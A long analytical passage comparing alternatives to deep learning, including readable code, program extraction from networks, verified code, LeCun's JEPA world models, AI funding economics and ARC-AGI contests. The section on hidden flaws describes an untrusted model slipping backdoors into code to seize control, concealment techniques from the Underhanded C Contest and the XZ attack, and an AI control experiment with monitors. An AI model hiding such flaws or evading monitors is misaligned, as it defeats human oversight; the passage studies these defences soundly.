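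Segerie and Gédéon's best evidence that plain code can go a long way is Stockfish, a chess program that used no deep learning before 2020. Between versions 1 and 10 its rating rose from 2748 to 3528 Elo points, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. A lead of 780 points means an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-780/400}}\approx 0.99,$$

so version 10 would take about 99% of the points in a match against version 1. Stockfish had superhuman strength in a program that one person could read. What happened next is less encouraging for the plan. In 2020 the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, which made the program clearly stronger, and in 2023 they deleted the hand-written evaluation altogether. Only the search through possible moves is still plain code.

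Two experiments with language models are closer to what Segerie and Gédéon propose. In Eureka, GPT-4 wrote reward functions for training simulated robots, and they outperformed those of human experts on 83% of the tasks. The reward functions were short and readable, but the robots' controllers were still neural networks. In Voyager, GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing small JavaScript functions, such as one for mining coal, and reusing them in later ones. Segerie and Gédéon would have people check the whole library of functions before the agent runs, and delete functions such as one for fighting humans. That would help, but the agent could still attack a player by combining functions for walking and swinging a pickaxe.

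They also estimated how large a human-like program would be. Someone who learned one concept a minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts. If each took about ten lines of code, the program would have 100 million lines, about as many as macOS. The history of hand-written vision systems gives little reason to believe the ten-line assumption, since nobody has managed to write rules by hand that recognise a dog in a photograph, even in ten thousand lines.

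Their own prototype ran into this problem. They tried to recognise one ImageNet category, made up mostly of daisies. Claude wrote a description of how the parts of a flower fit together, a segmentation model cut each photograph into pieces, and tiny networks learned to recognise petals and the central disc. Another network combined these to find flower heads, with 85% accuracy. The full system distinguished the flowers from other images with 76% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A single network under the same size limit reached 92%, so the readable design made three times as many errors. The researchers also had to sort the image pieces for training by hand, because Claude and another model were too unreliable at it. This was a first attempt by a small team, but it is the only direct comparison they offer.

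They describe three ways the idea could play out. The ratings are their own, and they call their reasoning armchair speculation.

| Path | What it involves | Feasibility | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive AI services | Many narrow programs that people can combine, such as separate ones for washing dishes and walking a dog | Very feasible | Very safe, but unstable in the very long run |
| Liberation | A language model directly writes a more capable successor in plain code | Feasible | Unsafe, but could permit some decisive act that makes the world stable |
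| Guided meditation | People and models gradually take an existing network apart and rewrite it as code | Very hard | Fairly safe, and could lead to a safer technology than deep learning |

"Feasible" seems far too strong a word for liberation. Nobody has written a readable program that produces text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and Segerie and Gédéon themselves call it an open question whether anyone can. The first path is believable because programmers at companies already follow it when they replace a classifier with a few rules.

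All three paths use neural networks to build the AI that would replace them, so powerful networks have to exist first. Segerie and Gédéon would confine these networks to laboratories under a multinational agreement and deploy only the code. They admit that such an agreement looks unstable and that the world is not heading towards one.

### Turning trained networks into programs

Guided meditation depends on extracting an algorithm from a network that has learned it. Eric Michaud, Max Tegmark and colleagues did this automatically for very small networks in "Opening the AI black box: program synthesis via mechanistic interpretability" (2024). They trained recurrent networks on simple algorithmic tasks. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry a few numbers forward as memory.

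Adding two binary numbers is a good example. At each step the network reads one digit from each number, $a$ and $b$, and outputs a digit of the sum. Suppose its memory turns out to take only two distinct values. The method labels them $c=0$ and $c=1$, then runs the network on all eight combinations of $a$, $b$ and $c$ and records the output and the next memory value. Finally it searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce the table:

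$$\text{output} = (a+b+c)\bmod 2,\qquad c_{\text{next}}=\left\lfloor\frac{a+b+c}{2}\right\rfloor .$$

The memory is the carried digit from school addition. These two lines replace all the weights, and one can prove that they add numbers of any length correctly, whereas the researchers could test the network on only a finite number of lengths.

The extraction method solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4, asked to write programs for the same tasks, solved 30. Extraction alone solved 13 of the tasks, and GPT-4 alone solved 11. That was a respectable result in early 2024, but we can infer little from it about today's language models, which are far better at programming. Extraction still has the advantage that it needs no human-written code to learn from.

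Scaling it up is the hard part. A memory of 20 independent yes-or-no values has more than a million possible states, and a memory of 300 has more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A language model stores thousands of numbers for every token it processes, and each number can take many more than two values, so nobody can list the model's states in a table.

Later researchers therefore tried to simplify the networks before reading them. In "Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. They then looked for the smallest part of each model that could still do a given task, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. These parts were about 16 times smaller than the corresponding parts of ordinary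 networks that predicted text equally well, and the researchers could follow the whole algorithm for matching quotation marks. But the sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability. They were also still neural networks, although someone could in principle copy the smallest algorithms into code.

Searching for a program directly has produced the better practical result so far. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, has language models propose changes to a program, runs each version and builds on the ones that score best. Google used it to decide which machine in a data centre should take the next job. If the job needs a share $c$ of a machine's free processing power and a share $m$ of its free memory, the program it found gives the machine the score

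$$-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and prefers the highest. A machine where the job would take 20% of both gets −2.4. One where it would take 50% of the processing power and 20% of the memory gets −3.6. The last two terms penalise imbalance, so that the job doesn't use up a machine's processors and leave memory stranded. Google reported that the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. It had considered a neural network trained by reinforcement learning for the job, and chose the code because it performed better and was easier to understand, debug and deploy. This is a real case of readable code beating deep learning for a place in an important system. The task had an exact score and two main inputs, which is about as favourable as conditions get.

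### Code with machine-checked proofs

Readable code can still be wrong, so some researchers have language models also write a proof that the code is correct. The model receives a formal specification and has to produce a program that a proof checker accepts. Tegmark and colleagues named this "vericoding" in a 2025 benchmark, to contrast it with "vibe coding", in which a user describes a program in English and gets code that may have bugs.

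For example, the specification for finding the largest number in a list requires that the result be in the list and that no number in the list exceed it. A program can go through the list and keep the largest number so far, $m$. To prove this works, the model must supply a statement that stays true throughout: after $i$ steps, $m$ is the largest of the first $i$ numbers. The checker confirms that the statement holds after the first step, that each further step preserves it, and that it implies the specification at the end, so the proof covers lists of every length.

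One benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. Language models with no special training solved 82% of those in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which adds proofs to Rust, and 27% in Lean. Dafny fills in many proof steps automatically, while in Lean the author usually has to write them out, which probably explains much of the difference. Scores on other tests have risen quickly. On an older Dafny test, where the program exists and only the hints for the checker are missing, the best score rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. On Verina, a set of 189 Lean tasks from 2025, general models at first proved fewer than 5% of their programs correct on a single try. Within a year the start-up Harmonic reported about 97% for its own specialised proving system.

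A larger test than these short tasks came in early 2026, when Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, had Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. Claude also proved the property that matters most to users, that compressing a file of up to a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original file. The programmer Kiran Gopinathan later ran the software on large amounts of malformed input. He found no memory errors in the verified code, but he found one in the runtime system that Lean programs rely on. He could also crash the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. Attackers would therefore target the parts that the proofs don't cover.

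Compression is unusually easy to specify, since everyone agrees that the file should come back unchanged. There is no comparable specification for a good answer to a medical question or a correct label for a photograph. Vericoding can therefore produce the parts of an AI system that store data, enforce permissions and carry out calculations, but it can't yet produce the part that does what a language model does. ARIA's proof tools are meant for the first kind of work. On Verina, models also wrote sound and complete specifications only about half the time.

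### Is a large program easier to understand?

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth challenges the premise of all these projects in "Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc" (2022), arguing that rule-based systems look transparent only because of their labels. He uses a textbook diagram in which the season affects the rain and the lawn sprinkler, and both make the pavement wet. The labels make the diagram look easy to understand, but nothing in the model itself connects the word "rain" to the weather. Without the words, the diagram is a few circles joined by arrows, no clearer than a neural network of the same size.

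He is right about the labels, but they can also mislead. A programmer who sees a variable called `is_adult` will probably not check whether the code compares the age with 18 or 16. A program that grows by thousands of automatic changes will have many such names, and some will no longer match what the code does.

The history of large software supports him too. Leahy and Alfour retell a former Oracle employee's account of the company's database, which has millions of lines of code and thousands of settings that affect one another in undocumented ways. After changing one line, a developer had to run millions of tests, which took days, then work through the thousands of failures. The story is anonymous and comes from a web forum, but many programmers would recognise it. Leahy and Alfour use it to argue that neural networks are worse still, since a network doesn't even have parts that one can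 test separately, but it is equally a warning about their own plan to build AI as readable code.

Language models don't seem to avoid the problem. Voyager's library had sensible functions such as `craftChest`, but Leahy and Alfour also found `catchFiveFishSafely` and `mineFiveCoalOresV2`, which are too narrow to reuse much. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported that 16 copies of Claude had written a C compiler of about 100,000 lines for about $20,000. It could compile the Linux operating system, but towards the end of the project new features often broke old ones. Researchers had proved CompCert correct, but nobody had done so for this compiler.

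Reading all the code may be feasible. At 200 lines an hour and 1,500 hours a year, 100 million lines would take about 330 person-years, which a large AI company could afford. Understanding how the parts interact is much harder. Ten million concepts form about 50 trillion pairs, and reviewing each function separately doesn't check how any of those pairs interact.

In experiments, people have also struggled to check models and rules that they could read. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked participants to predict apartment prices using a simple formula. Those who could see a formula with only two inputs were better at working out what it would predict. But people who could see inside the formula were worse at noticing its serious mistakes than people who saw only its answers, apparently because they had too much information to take in. In "STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic" (2023),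 Ho Chit Siu and colleagues gave 62 people formal rules for a robot in a game of capture-the-flag and asked whether the rules would keep it safe and let it win. Average accuracy was 45%, even though the rules were only a few lines long and some participants knew formal methods well.

Code still has some advantages when the names in it are meaningless. An engineer can trace which functions use a value, run one function alone, or replace it and know that unconnected parts will not change, whereas a change to a network's weights can affect its behaviour on any input. Companies regularly analyse malicious programs whose names the attackers have removed. The work is slow and expensive, but they can usually establish what a given piece does. Interpretability researchers can't yet do this for most of a frontier model.

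Leahy and Alfour also argue that readable code would make it easier for courts to assign responsibility for discrimination. If a social network ranked posts with ordinary code and someone added a line that demoted an ethnic minority, a court could find the line and the person who wrote it. With a learned ranking, the company can blame the algorithm. The argument works for crude discrimination, but a program could also demote people by postcode, device and time of day, in separate places that each have an innocent explanation. A court would then need statistics on the outcomes, as it would with a neural network.

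Wentworth's argument therefore refutes the claim that explicit code is inherently transparent, but it doesn't show that code and networks of the same size are equally hard to understand. Nobody has compared them at the same level of ability either, because no plain program does what a frontier model does. If such a program needed a billion lines, its advantages might not be worth much.

### Hidden flaws in code from an untrusted model

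Constructability relies on the networks it would replace to write its code. If those networks are not safe enough to deploy, trusting them to write it may also be unsafe. A model with aims of its own could hide a flaw in the code that lets it, or a later model, take control of the finished system.

People are already good at hiding flaws in code. The Underhanded C Contest invited programmers to write innocent-looking code that misbehaves. In 2015 the task was to write software for arms inspectors that compares a radiation measurement from a warhead with a reference, but accepts fakes under certain conditions. The winner, Linus Åkesson, made two files use different byte sizes for the same kind of number, so that the comparison ran on scrambled data even though each file looked fine. In 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered an attack on real users after noticing that logins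 on a test machine were taking half a second too long. Review had missed a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool on most Linux systems. A trusted volunteer had spent two years working up to it and had hidden it in what looked like test files.

One reply is to forbid the kinds of code in which flaws are hard to find. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has such rules for spacecraft software. Every loop must have a limit that a checking tool can confirm, functions may not call themselves, and programs may not request more memory after startup. No tool can find every bug in arbitrary programs, but tools can find many more of the bugs in programs this restricted. The rules also make it harder to write anything complicated, which is a drawback for software that is supposed to rival a neural network.

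Proofs give stronger protection where a specification exists, but a hostile author will look for what the specification leaves out. If the specification only requires a sorting program to return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. A better specification also requires the output to contain the same items as the input, but it still doesn't prevent the program from leaking information about those items through its running time. People find such gaps by thinking about what an attacker might want, which is hard to automate with an untrusted model.

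Another reply comes from a field called AI control, which treats the AI that writes the code as an enemy from the start. In a 2023 experiment, Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research had GPT-4 slip backdoors into some of its solutions to programming problems. GPT-3.5, which was weaker but trusted, rated each solution for suspiciousness and rewrote the most suspicious ones, and people could inspect a few. The best combinations of these measures stopped most of the backdoors and kept most of the benefit of using GPT-4. But the problems were short, and the GPT-4 of 2023 was bad at hiding things. Newer models are better at evading monitors, and a codebase of millions of lines has many more places to hide a backdoor than a programming exercise.

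Segerie and Gédéon assume they can neglect this kind of deep deception, which they think people overestimate. That is a fair working assumption for a dishwasher robot, since its code would be short and a model would gain little from corrupting it. The assumption is much harder to accept for the liberation path, where an untrusted model would write a system more capable than itself and people would have to find whatever it had hidden.

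## AMI Labs and what investors fund

Limited funding was one reason Conjecture changed direction before it announced its closure in March 2026. That same month, Yann LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, announced it had raised $1.03 billion. AMI Labs was less than three months old and had nothing to sell. LeCun also wants to replace large language models, but with a different kind of neural network that would learn how the physical world behaves and choose actions by predicting their results.

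AMI would therefore change the architecture and the training objective but still use deep learning. Its networks' weights would be as hard to interpret as a language model's.

### Why LeCun expects language models to fall short

LeCun argues that text contains too little information about the world. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told a Paris conference in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In earlier talks, he compared the amounts of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at 2 megabytes a second the optic nerves have carried about $1.15\times10^{14}$ bytes in that time. A training set of 30 trillion tokens, at three bytes each, contains $0.9\times10^{14}$ bytes.

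Counting bytes overstates how much information video contains, because one moment looks almost the same as the next, while people write text to record what they think is worth recording. LeCun replies that this repetition allows a network to learn without labels. But people born blind also come to understand the physical world well, so the amount of visual data can't fully explain that understanding. Many frontier models now also train on images.

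The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes LeCun as expecting language models to become more useful wherever writing code helps, though "it's not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". Their progress on software and mathematics doesn't refute his view, since a model can be excellent at both and still be unable to load a dishwasher, but it does weaken the case for replacing them in office work.

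### How JEPA learns from video

LeCun proposed the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in 2022. An embedding is the list of numbers a network produces from its input. A JEPA predicts the embedding of whatever is missing or comes next, whereas a language model predicts the next token and a video generator predicts pixels.

Much of what a camera records is unpredictable. When a car drives past a tree, the car's path is easy to predict but the movement of each leaf is not. Suppose a pixel on the tree is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). A network trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting 0.5, so the tree becomes a grey blur. Newer video generators avoid the blur by picking one sharp possibility, but they still have to generate every leaf. A JEPA can keep the car in its representation and omit the leaves.

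The main published test of the idea is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and his colleagues developed at Meta. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained it on more than a million hours of video. They hid parts of each clip. An encoder $E$ turned the visible part $x$ into numbers, and a predictor $P$ used them to guess the representation of the hidden part $y$. Both are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Leaving out the signal that tells the predictor which patches are missing, training minimised

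$$\lVert P(E(x))-\bar E(y)\rVert_1,$$

the sum of the absolute differences between the guess and the target.

The encoder could minimise this loss without learning anything useful by turning every video into the same list of zeros, which would make every guess right. Researchers call this collapse. To prevent it, the team took the targets from $\bar E$, a copy of the encoder whose weights are a slowly moving average of the original's and which gradient descent could not adjust directly. Other teams add a penalty for representations that vary too little.

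### Planning a robot's movements

Because training on video had not taught the model what a robot's commands do, the team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with records of the arm's position. The predictor estimates the representation of the next frame from the current frame and a proposed movement.

To give the robot a task, someone supplies a photograph of the desired result. If $z$ represents the current frame and $z_g$ the photograph, the planner looks for the movement $a$ that minimises

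$$\lVert P(z,a)-z_g\rVert_1 .$$

Suppose the gripper is 10 centimetres from a cup. The planner tries movements of 2, 5, 9 and 13 centimetres and predicts they would leave gaps of 8, 5, 1 and 3. It keeps the best two, samples new movements around their average of 11, and repeats the process to narrow the search. The real planner tried 800 movements per round for ten rounds. The robot then made the chosen movement, took another picture and planned again.

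Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a robot model trained to imitate recorded movements. Octo had learned from more than a million recordings before the team adapted it to the same kind of arm, while the system's predictor learned from 23,000.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
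|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

In one of the laboratories, the team also planned movements with Cosmos, a video generator from NVIDIA. Cosmos needed four minutes per movement and never picked up and placed an object. V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds and succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes the difference in planning time as a 15-fold speed advantage. This understates the difference, because V-JEPA 2 also considered ten times as many movements, which makes it about 150 times faster per movement considered. Some of the difference probably comes from size, since the Cosmos model has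 7 billion weights and V-JEPA 2 has about 1.3 billion.

These are good results for so little robot data, but the trials were few. Eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 44% to 97%. The robot also succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at the grasping task alone, even though the longer task includes a grasp, so the rates must depend a good deal on how the researchers set up each task.

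People also did part of the planning. For pick-and-place, they supplied three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in its final position, and decided how many steps to spend on each. They tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. In the comparison with Cosmos, the planner planned only one movement ahead. With 100 possible movements per step, there are ten billion possible five-step plans, and prediction errors build up because each prediction starts from the last one.

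LeCun's proposed solution is a hierarchy in which one model plans in large steps, such as "fetch the cup", and another works out the movements. *VJEPA* (2026) describes this part of his 2022 proposal as conceptual. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the performance of JEPA planners so far "promising yet still limited". Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that theoretical papers from LeCun's circle in May supported the JEPA objective but current models remained brittle.

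LeCun and Randall Balestriero make a newer, bolder claim in a study that went online on 29 October 2026. They say that a small model well supplied with data represents the world better than a language model 660 times larger, according to Cadot (2026) in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*. That would be evidence against relying on size alone, but it would not show that the small model can do a language model's work. Assran and colleagues attached V-JEPA 2 to a language model to answer questions about videos, and they also suggest linking the two so that people can give a robot its goals in words. JEPA may therefore end up as a component alongside language models.

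### Is a planner with explicit goals safer?

Preventing catastrophe is not LeCun's reason for leaving language models. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the hacking incidents of 2026 were "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test agents.

LeCun claims that his design is easier to control. AMI Labs promises on its website that its systems will plan "subject to safety guardrails", and VentureBeat quotes him as saying that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". In the formula above, an engineer could add a rule that rejects any movement predicted to bring the gripper within 20 centimetres of a person. The goal and the rule would be separate from the weights, so the engineer could change either without retraining. This is an advantage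 over a language model, whose goals, if it has any, are somewhere in its weights.

But the rule applies to what the learned world model predicts, which may differ from what happens. In one of the V-JEPA 2 tests, the movement the model rated best was only about half as long as the correct one. The arm could recover by planning again, but a system that misjudges its distance from a person may not get a chance to correct the error. Searching thousands of options also favours those whose dangers the model underestimates, as it would in an agent built on Scientist AI. And nobody can audit a learned world model as they could a formal one.

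The claim also leaves the problem of badly chosen goals largely unsolved, because a system that can only pursue its goal will pursue a harmful one just as reliably. JEPA could reduce implicit agency by making the intended goal explicit, while producing AI that is more openly goal-directed than a chatbot.

### How AMI raised a billion dollars

LeCun spent about 12 years at Meta. According to Cyprus Mail (2026), the company reorganised its AI work in June 2025 under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI, as it put more effort into language models. LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November that he was leaving. By 19 December he was in talks to raise money at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion (Smith, 2025).

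AMI first sought €500 million and raised €890 million, or $1.03 billion, according to ABC Money's *AI World Models Funding Explodes To $1B For LeCun Startup* (2026). The company was valued at $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Adding the $1.03 billion brings the valuation to $4.53 billion, which implies that the new investors received about 23% of the company.

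Jeff Bezos's investment office and four venture capital firms led the round. NVIDIA, Samsung, Toyota Ventures and two state-owned investors, Singapore's Temasek and France's Bpifrance, also took part. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warns in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that the company is starting with fundamental research and should not be expected to have a product in three months or revenue in six. According to ABC Money, commercial uses could take years.

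AMI was still at the research stage in September 2026. Its co-founder Michael Rabbat, who had worked on V-JEPA 2, said it had no plans to announce products or dates, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*. AMI had begun work in manufacturing and biomedicine. An early partner is Nabla, a digital health company that LeBrun used to run and now chairs, so the partnership is weak evidence of outside demand.

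AMI does not ask anyone to stop deploying language models. It can sell to factories before its systems match language models at office work, but language models will keep improving while AMI does its research.

### The budgets side by side

AMI's seed round is larger than the public funding for either Safeguarded AI or Scientist AI, but tiny compared with what the largest technology companies spend. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, citing figures the Financial Times compiled after the companies' first-quarter results. The closest American public programme is DARPA's AI Next campaign of 2018, which included research on machines that explain their decisions and reason from context. DARPA later added a narrower programme, ANSR, to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Mondaq's *Key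 Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026) gives the two governments' contributions to LawZero as upper limits.

| Who gets or spends it | Amount | Date | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | Seed round, March 2026 | Researchers and computing power to develop learned world models |
| LawZero | Up to C$150 million and €100 million | Commitment, September 2026 | Staff, computing infrastructure in Canada and an office in Germany |
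| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Programme running since 2024 | Theory, proof tools and verified security software |
| DARPA's AI Next | More than $2 billion | Announced September 2018, over several years | New and existing research programmes across AI |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | About $725 billion | Plans for 2026 | Mostly data centres and the chips in them |

At that rate, the four companies spend as much as AMI raised in its seed round about every twelve and a half hours. The comparison exaggerates the difference in research funding, because most data centres serve paying customers and AMI's money has to cover several years of salaries. AMI can also rent the same kinds of chips. But if the companies used even a small share of their computing power for experiments, it would be more than any of the alternative programmes can afford.

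### Why investors pay for a possible gain in capability

Venture investors can lose only what they put in, but a success can return many times that amount. If they give AMI a 5% chance of success and expect it to be worthless otherwise, a successful AMI would have to be worth 20 times its $4.53 billion valuation, or about $91 billion, for them to break even on average. Later share issues and years of waiting would raise that figure. Investors already value OpenAI and Anthropic at far more than $91 billion, so the bet can make sense even to someone who thinks LeCun is probably wrong.

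Other young companies have raised money on similar terms. World Labs, which also builds world models, raised $1 billion in February 2026. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop in 2026 to automate scientific research. CNA's *AI startup Discovery Loop seeks around $50 billion valuation, Business Insider reports* says that by September the company was seeking a valuation of $50 billion, weeks after discussing one of about $10 billion. AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, citing the Financial Times, later reported that it had raised $1.2 billion and hired 43 people.

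Investors will also fund safety if it comes with a chance of much greater capability. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, raised $2 billion for Safe Superintelligence in 2025 at a reported valuation of $32 billion, although the company had no product. If the company succeeds, it will own a superintelligence, whereas a company that only makes other people's AI safer has much less to sell.

### Why a safety guarantee is hard to sell

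A company that buys safer AI pays the full price but gets only part of the benefit, because much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. The law can make the company pay for that harm, but only until it runs out of money. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a one in a thousand chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage. Preventing this is worth up to $1 billion to society but at most $10 million to the company's owners, since they can't lose more than the company. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in 1986.

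Buyers also struggle to tell a good guarantee from a bad one. "The Market for 'Lemons'" (George Akerlof, 1970) showed that when buyers can't judge quality, they won't pay extra for it, and sellers of better goods may leave the market. A machine-checked proof should help because anyone can run the checker. But few buyers of a grid controller could judge whether the world model behind the proof is right, and a competitor can advertise its controller as safe at no extra cost.

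The programmes' funding fits this explanation. ARIA's money comes from the state, and LawZero's comes from donors and governments. Conjecture had private investors, but its safer design did not win enough business to keep it going. AMI raised far more than these three without having a product. That counts against a simpler explanation, which is that none of the three had a finished product to offer, so the market has not really tested a guarantee yet.

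### How industry money narrows research

Companies also influence which methods researchers study. In "A narrowing of AI research?" (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos sorted AI papers from a large preprint archive by topic and measured how varied they were. One measure of this kind is

$$\sum_{i\ne j} p_i\,p_j\,d_{ij},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of work on topic $i$ and $d_{ij}$ is how different two topics are. For two completely different topics ($d=1$), it gives 0.5 if each gets half the work and 0.18 if the split is 90 to 10.

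"A Narrowing of AI Research?" found that the variety of AI research had stopped growing in the years before the study, even though the field was growing quickly. Research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than purely academic research and had more influence. Companies specialised in deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other methods and on AI's effects on society. This doesn't prove that company money caused the narrowing, because deep learning had started winning contests and academics had good reasons of their own to switch.

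Later data show industry's influence growing. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in Science in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs in the United States took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Stanford's 2025 AI Index put industry's share of notable models at nearly 90% in 2024. These figures measure who does the work, not how varied it is, so they support Klinger and colleagues' findings only indirectly.

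AMI is a partial exception, since private investors are funding an approach that most of the industry does not follow, though it is still deep learning. On its website, AMI promises open publications and open-source software, which would let others build on its work, but Cadena 3 reports that Rabbat stressed discretion about the technology.

### What governments could change

Grants are the obvious way to fund methods without a market, and Canadian grants helped keep neural network research going until the networks won contests. A rival to deep learning now needs more money than that. The public grant committed to LawZero is closer to the amount required.

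Governments can also be the first customers. According to John Tilton's 1971 history of the semiconductor industry, the American military bought practically all integrated circuits in 1962, at an average price of $50. By 1968 the price was $2.33 and the military's share was 37%. A government that bought only verified controllers for its power grids could give the makers of those controllers a similar start. Military buying worked for circuits partly because the military needed small, light electronics and could test whether a chip worked. A safety guarantee would be harder for officials to test.

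Liability can make companies care about harm to others. "Why Information Security is Hard" (Ross Anderson, 2001) compares how American and British banks handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. American banks had to prove that the customer was wrong, while British customers had to prove that the bank was. British banks became careless and suffered waves of fraud. American banks suffered much less, although they spent less on security. The European Union's 2024 product liability law applies the same logic to software, including AI, and member states have until December 2026 to adopt it. Where damage could exceed a company's assets, liability also needs compulsory insurance, and insurers would then have a reason to charge companies less if their systems came with a good guarantee.

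A prize pays only for results and leaves the method open. DARPA offered $1 million in 2004 for a driverless car that could cross a desert course of about 140 miles, and the best entry covered little more than seven miles. The next year it offered $2 million, and five vehicles finished. A prize of that size would not pay for training a frontier model, so it suits cheap methods or teams that already have backers. A prize also needs a test that contestants can't pass by exploiting loopholes. A desert finish line meets that requirement, but nobody has an equally simple test for safe AI.

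## Rival methods tested on the same tasks

Since 2020, hand-built search programs, neural networks and mixtures of the two have competed on the same puzzles in a series of prize contests. François Chollet, the creator of the deep learning library Keras, published the first set of puzzles in 2019 while at Google. He thought deep learning systems mostly reuse skills from their training data, so he gave every puzzle its own rule. A contestant's program sees a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and gets two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

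The puzzles, which Chollet later renamed ARC-AGI, require only basic ideas about objects, counting and shapes, not language or factual knowledge. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the secret test puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024).

### A puzzle and the program that solves it

Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. In this miniature version, 0 is black, 1 is blue and 2 is red:

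$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}\to\begin{bmatrix}0&0&2\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}\qquad\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}\to\begin{bmatrix}0&0&2\\0&2&2\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}\qquad\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\1&1&0\end{bmatrix}\to\;?$$

Program synthesis starts with a library of simple operations, such as "mirror left to right", "rotate a quarter turn clockwise" and "turn blue into red". No single operation reproduces the examples, so the search tries pairs. "Rotate, then turn red" fits the first example but not the second. "Mirror, then turn red" fits both, so the search applies it to the third grid and gets a red shape in the bottom right corner.

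Searching for programs is difficult because the number of combinations grows rapidly with each added step. A library of 100 operations gives 10,000 two-step programs, which a computer can check almost instantly, but a trillion six-step programs.

Even so, this method won the first contest, which 913 teams entered on the competition website Kaggle in 2020. The winner, known as icecuber, solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. No deep learning entry scored above 1%, and GPT-3 solved none of the public puzzles. Chollet and colleagues report that all the 2020 entries together would have solved 49%, so hand-built search was further ahead than the winning score alone shows.

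### How networks took the lead

Hand-built search improved slowly as its libraries of operations got better, and its best single entry had reached 40% by 2024. Neural networks improved faster once researchers let them adapt to each puzzle. In test-time training, a program makes extra examples from a puzzle's pairs, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours. It then uses gradient descent to adjust a pretrained model's weights to that puzzle before predicting the answer. The ARChitects won the 2024 contest this way with 53.5%. MindsAI scored 55.5% but was ineligible for a prize because it didn't publish its code. No model that predicted answers directly with fixed weights scored above 11%.

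Other researchers still searched over programs but had a language model suggest them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs per puzzle, ran them on the examples and asked the model to debug the most promising ones. He scored 43% on a separate set of hidden puzzles. Chollet and colleagues judged this not yet clearly better than hand-built search using a similar amount of computation. They estimated that Greenblatt's method would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%.

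In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, and 87.5% when given far more computing power. It was a general model, although it had trained on the public practice puzzles, as contestants are allowed to do. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run the contests, concluded in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating.

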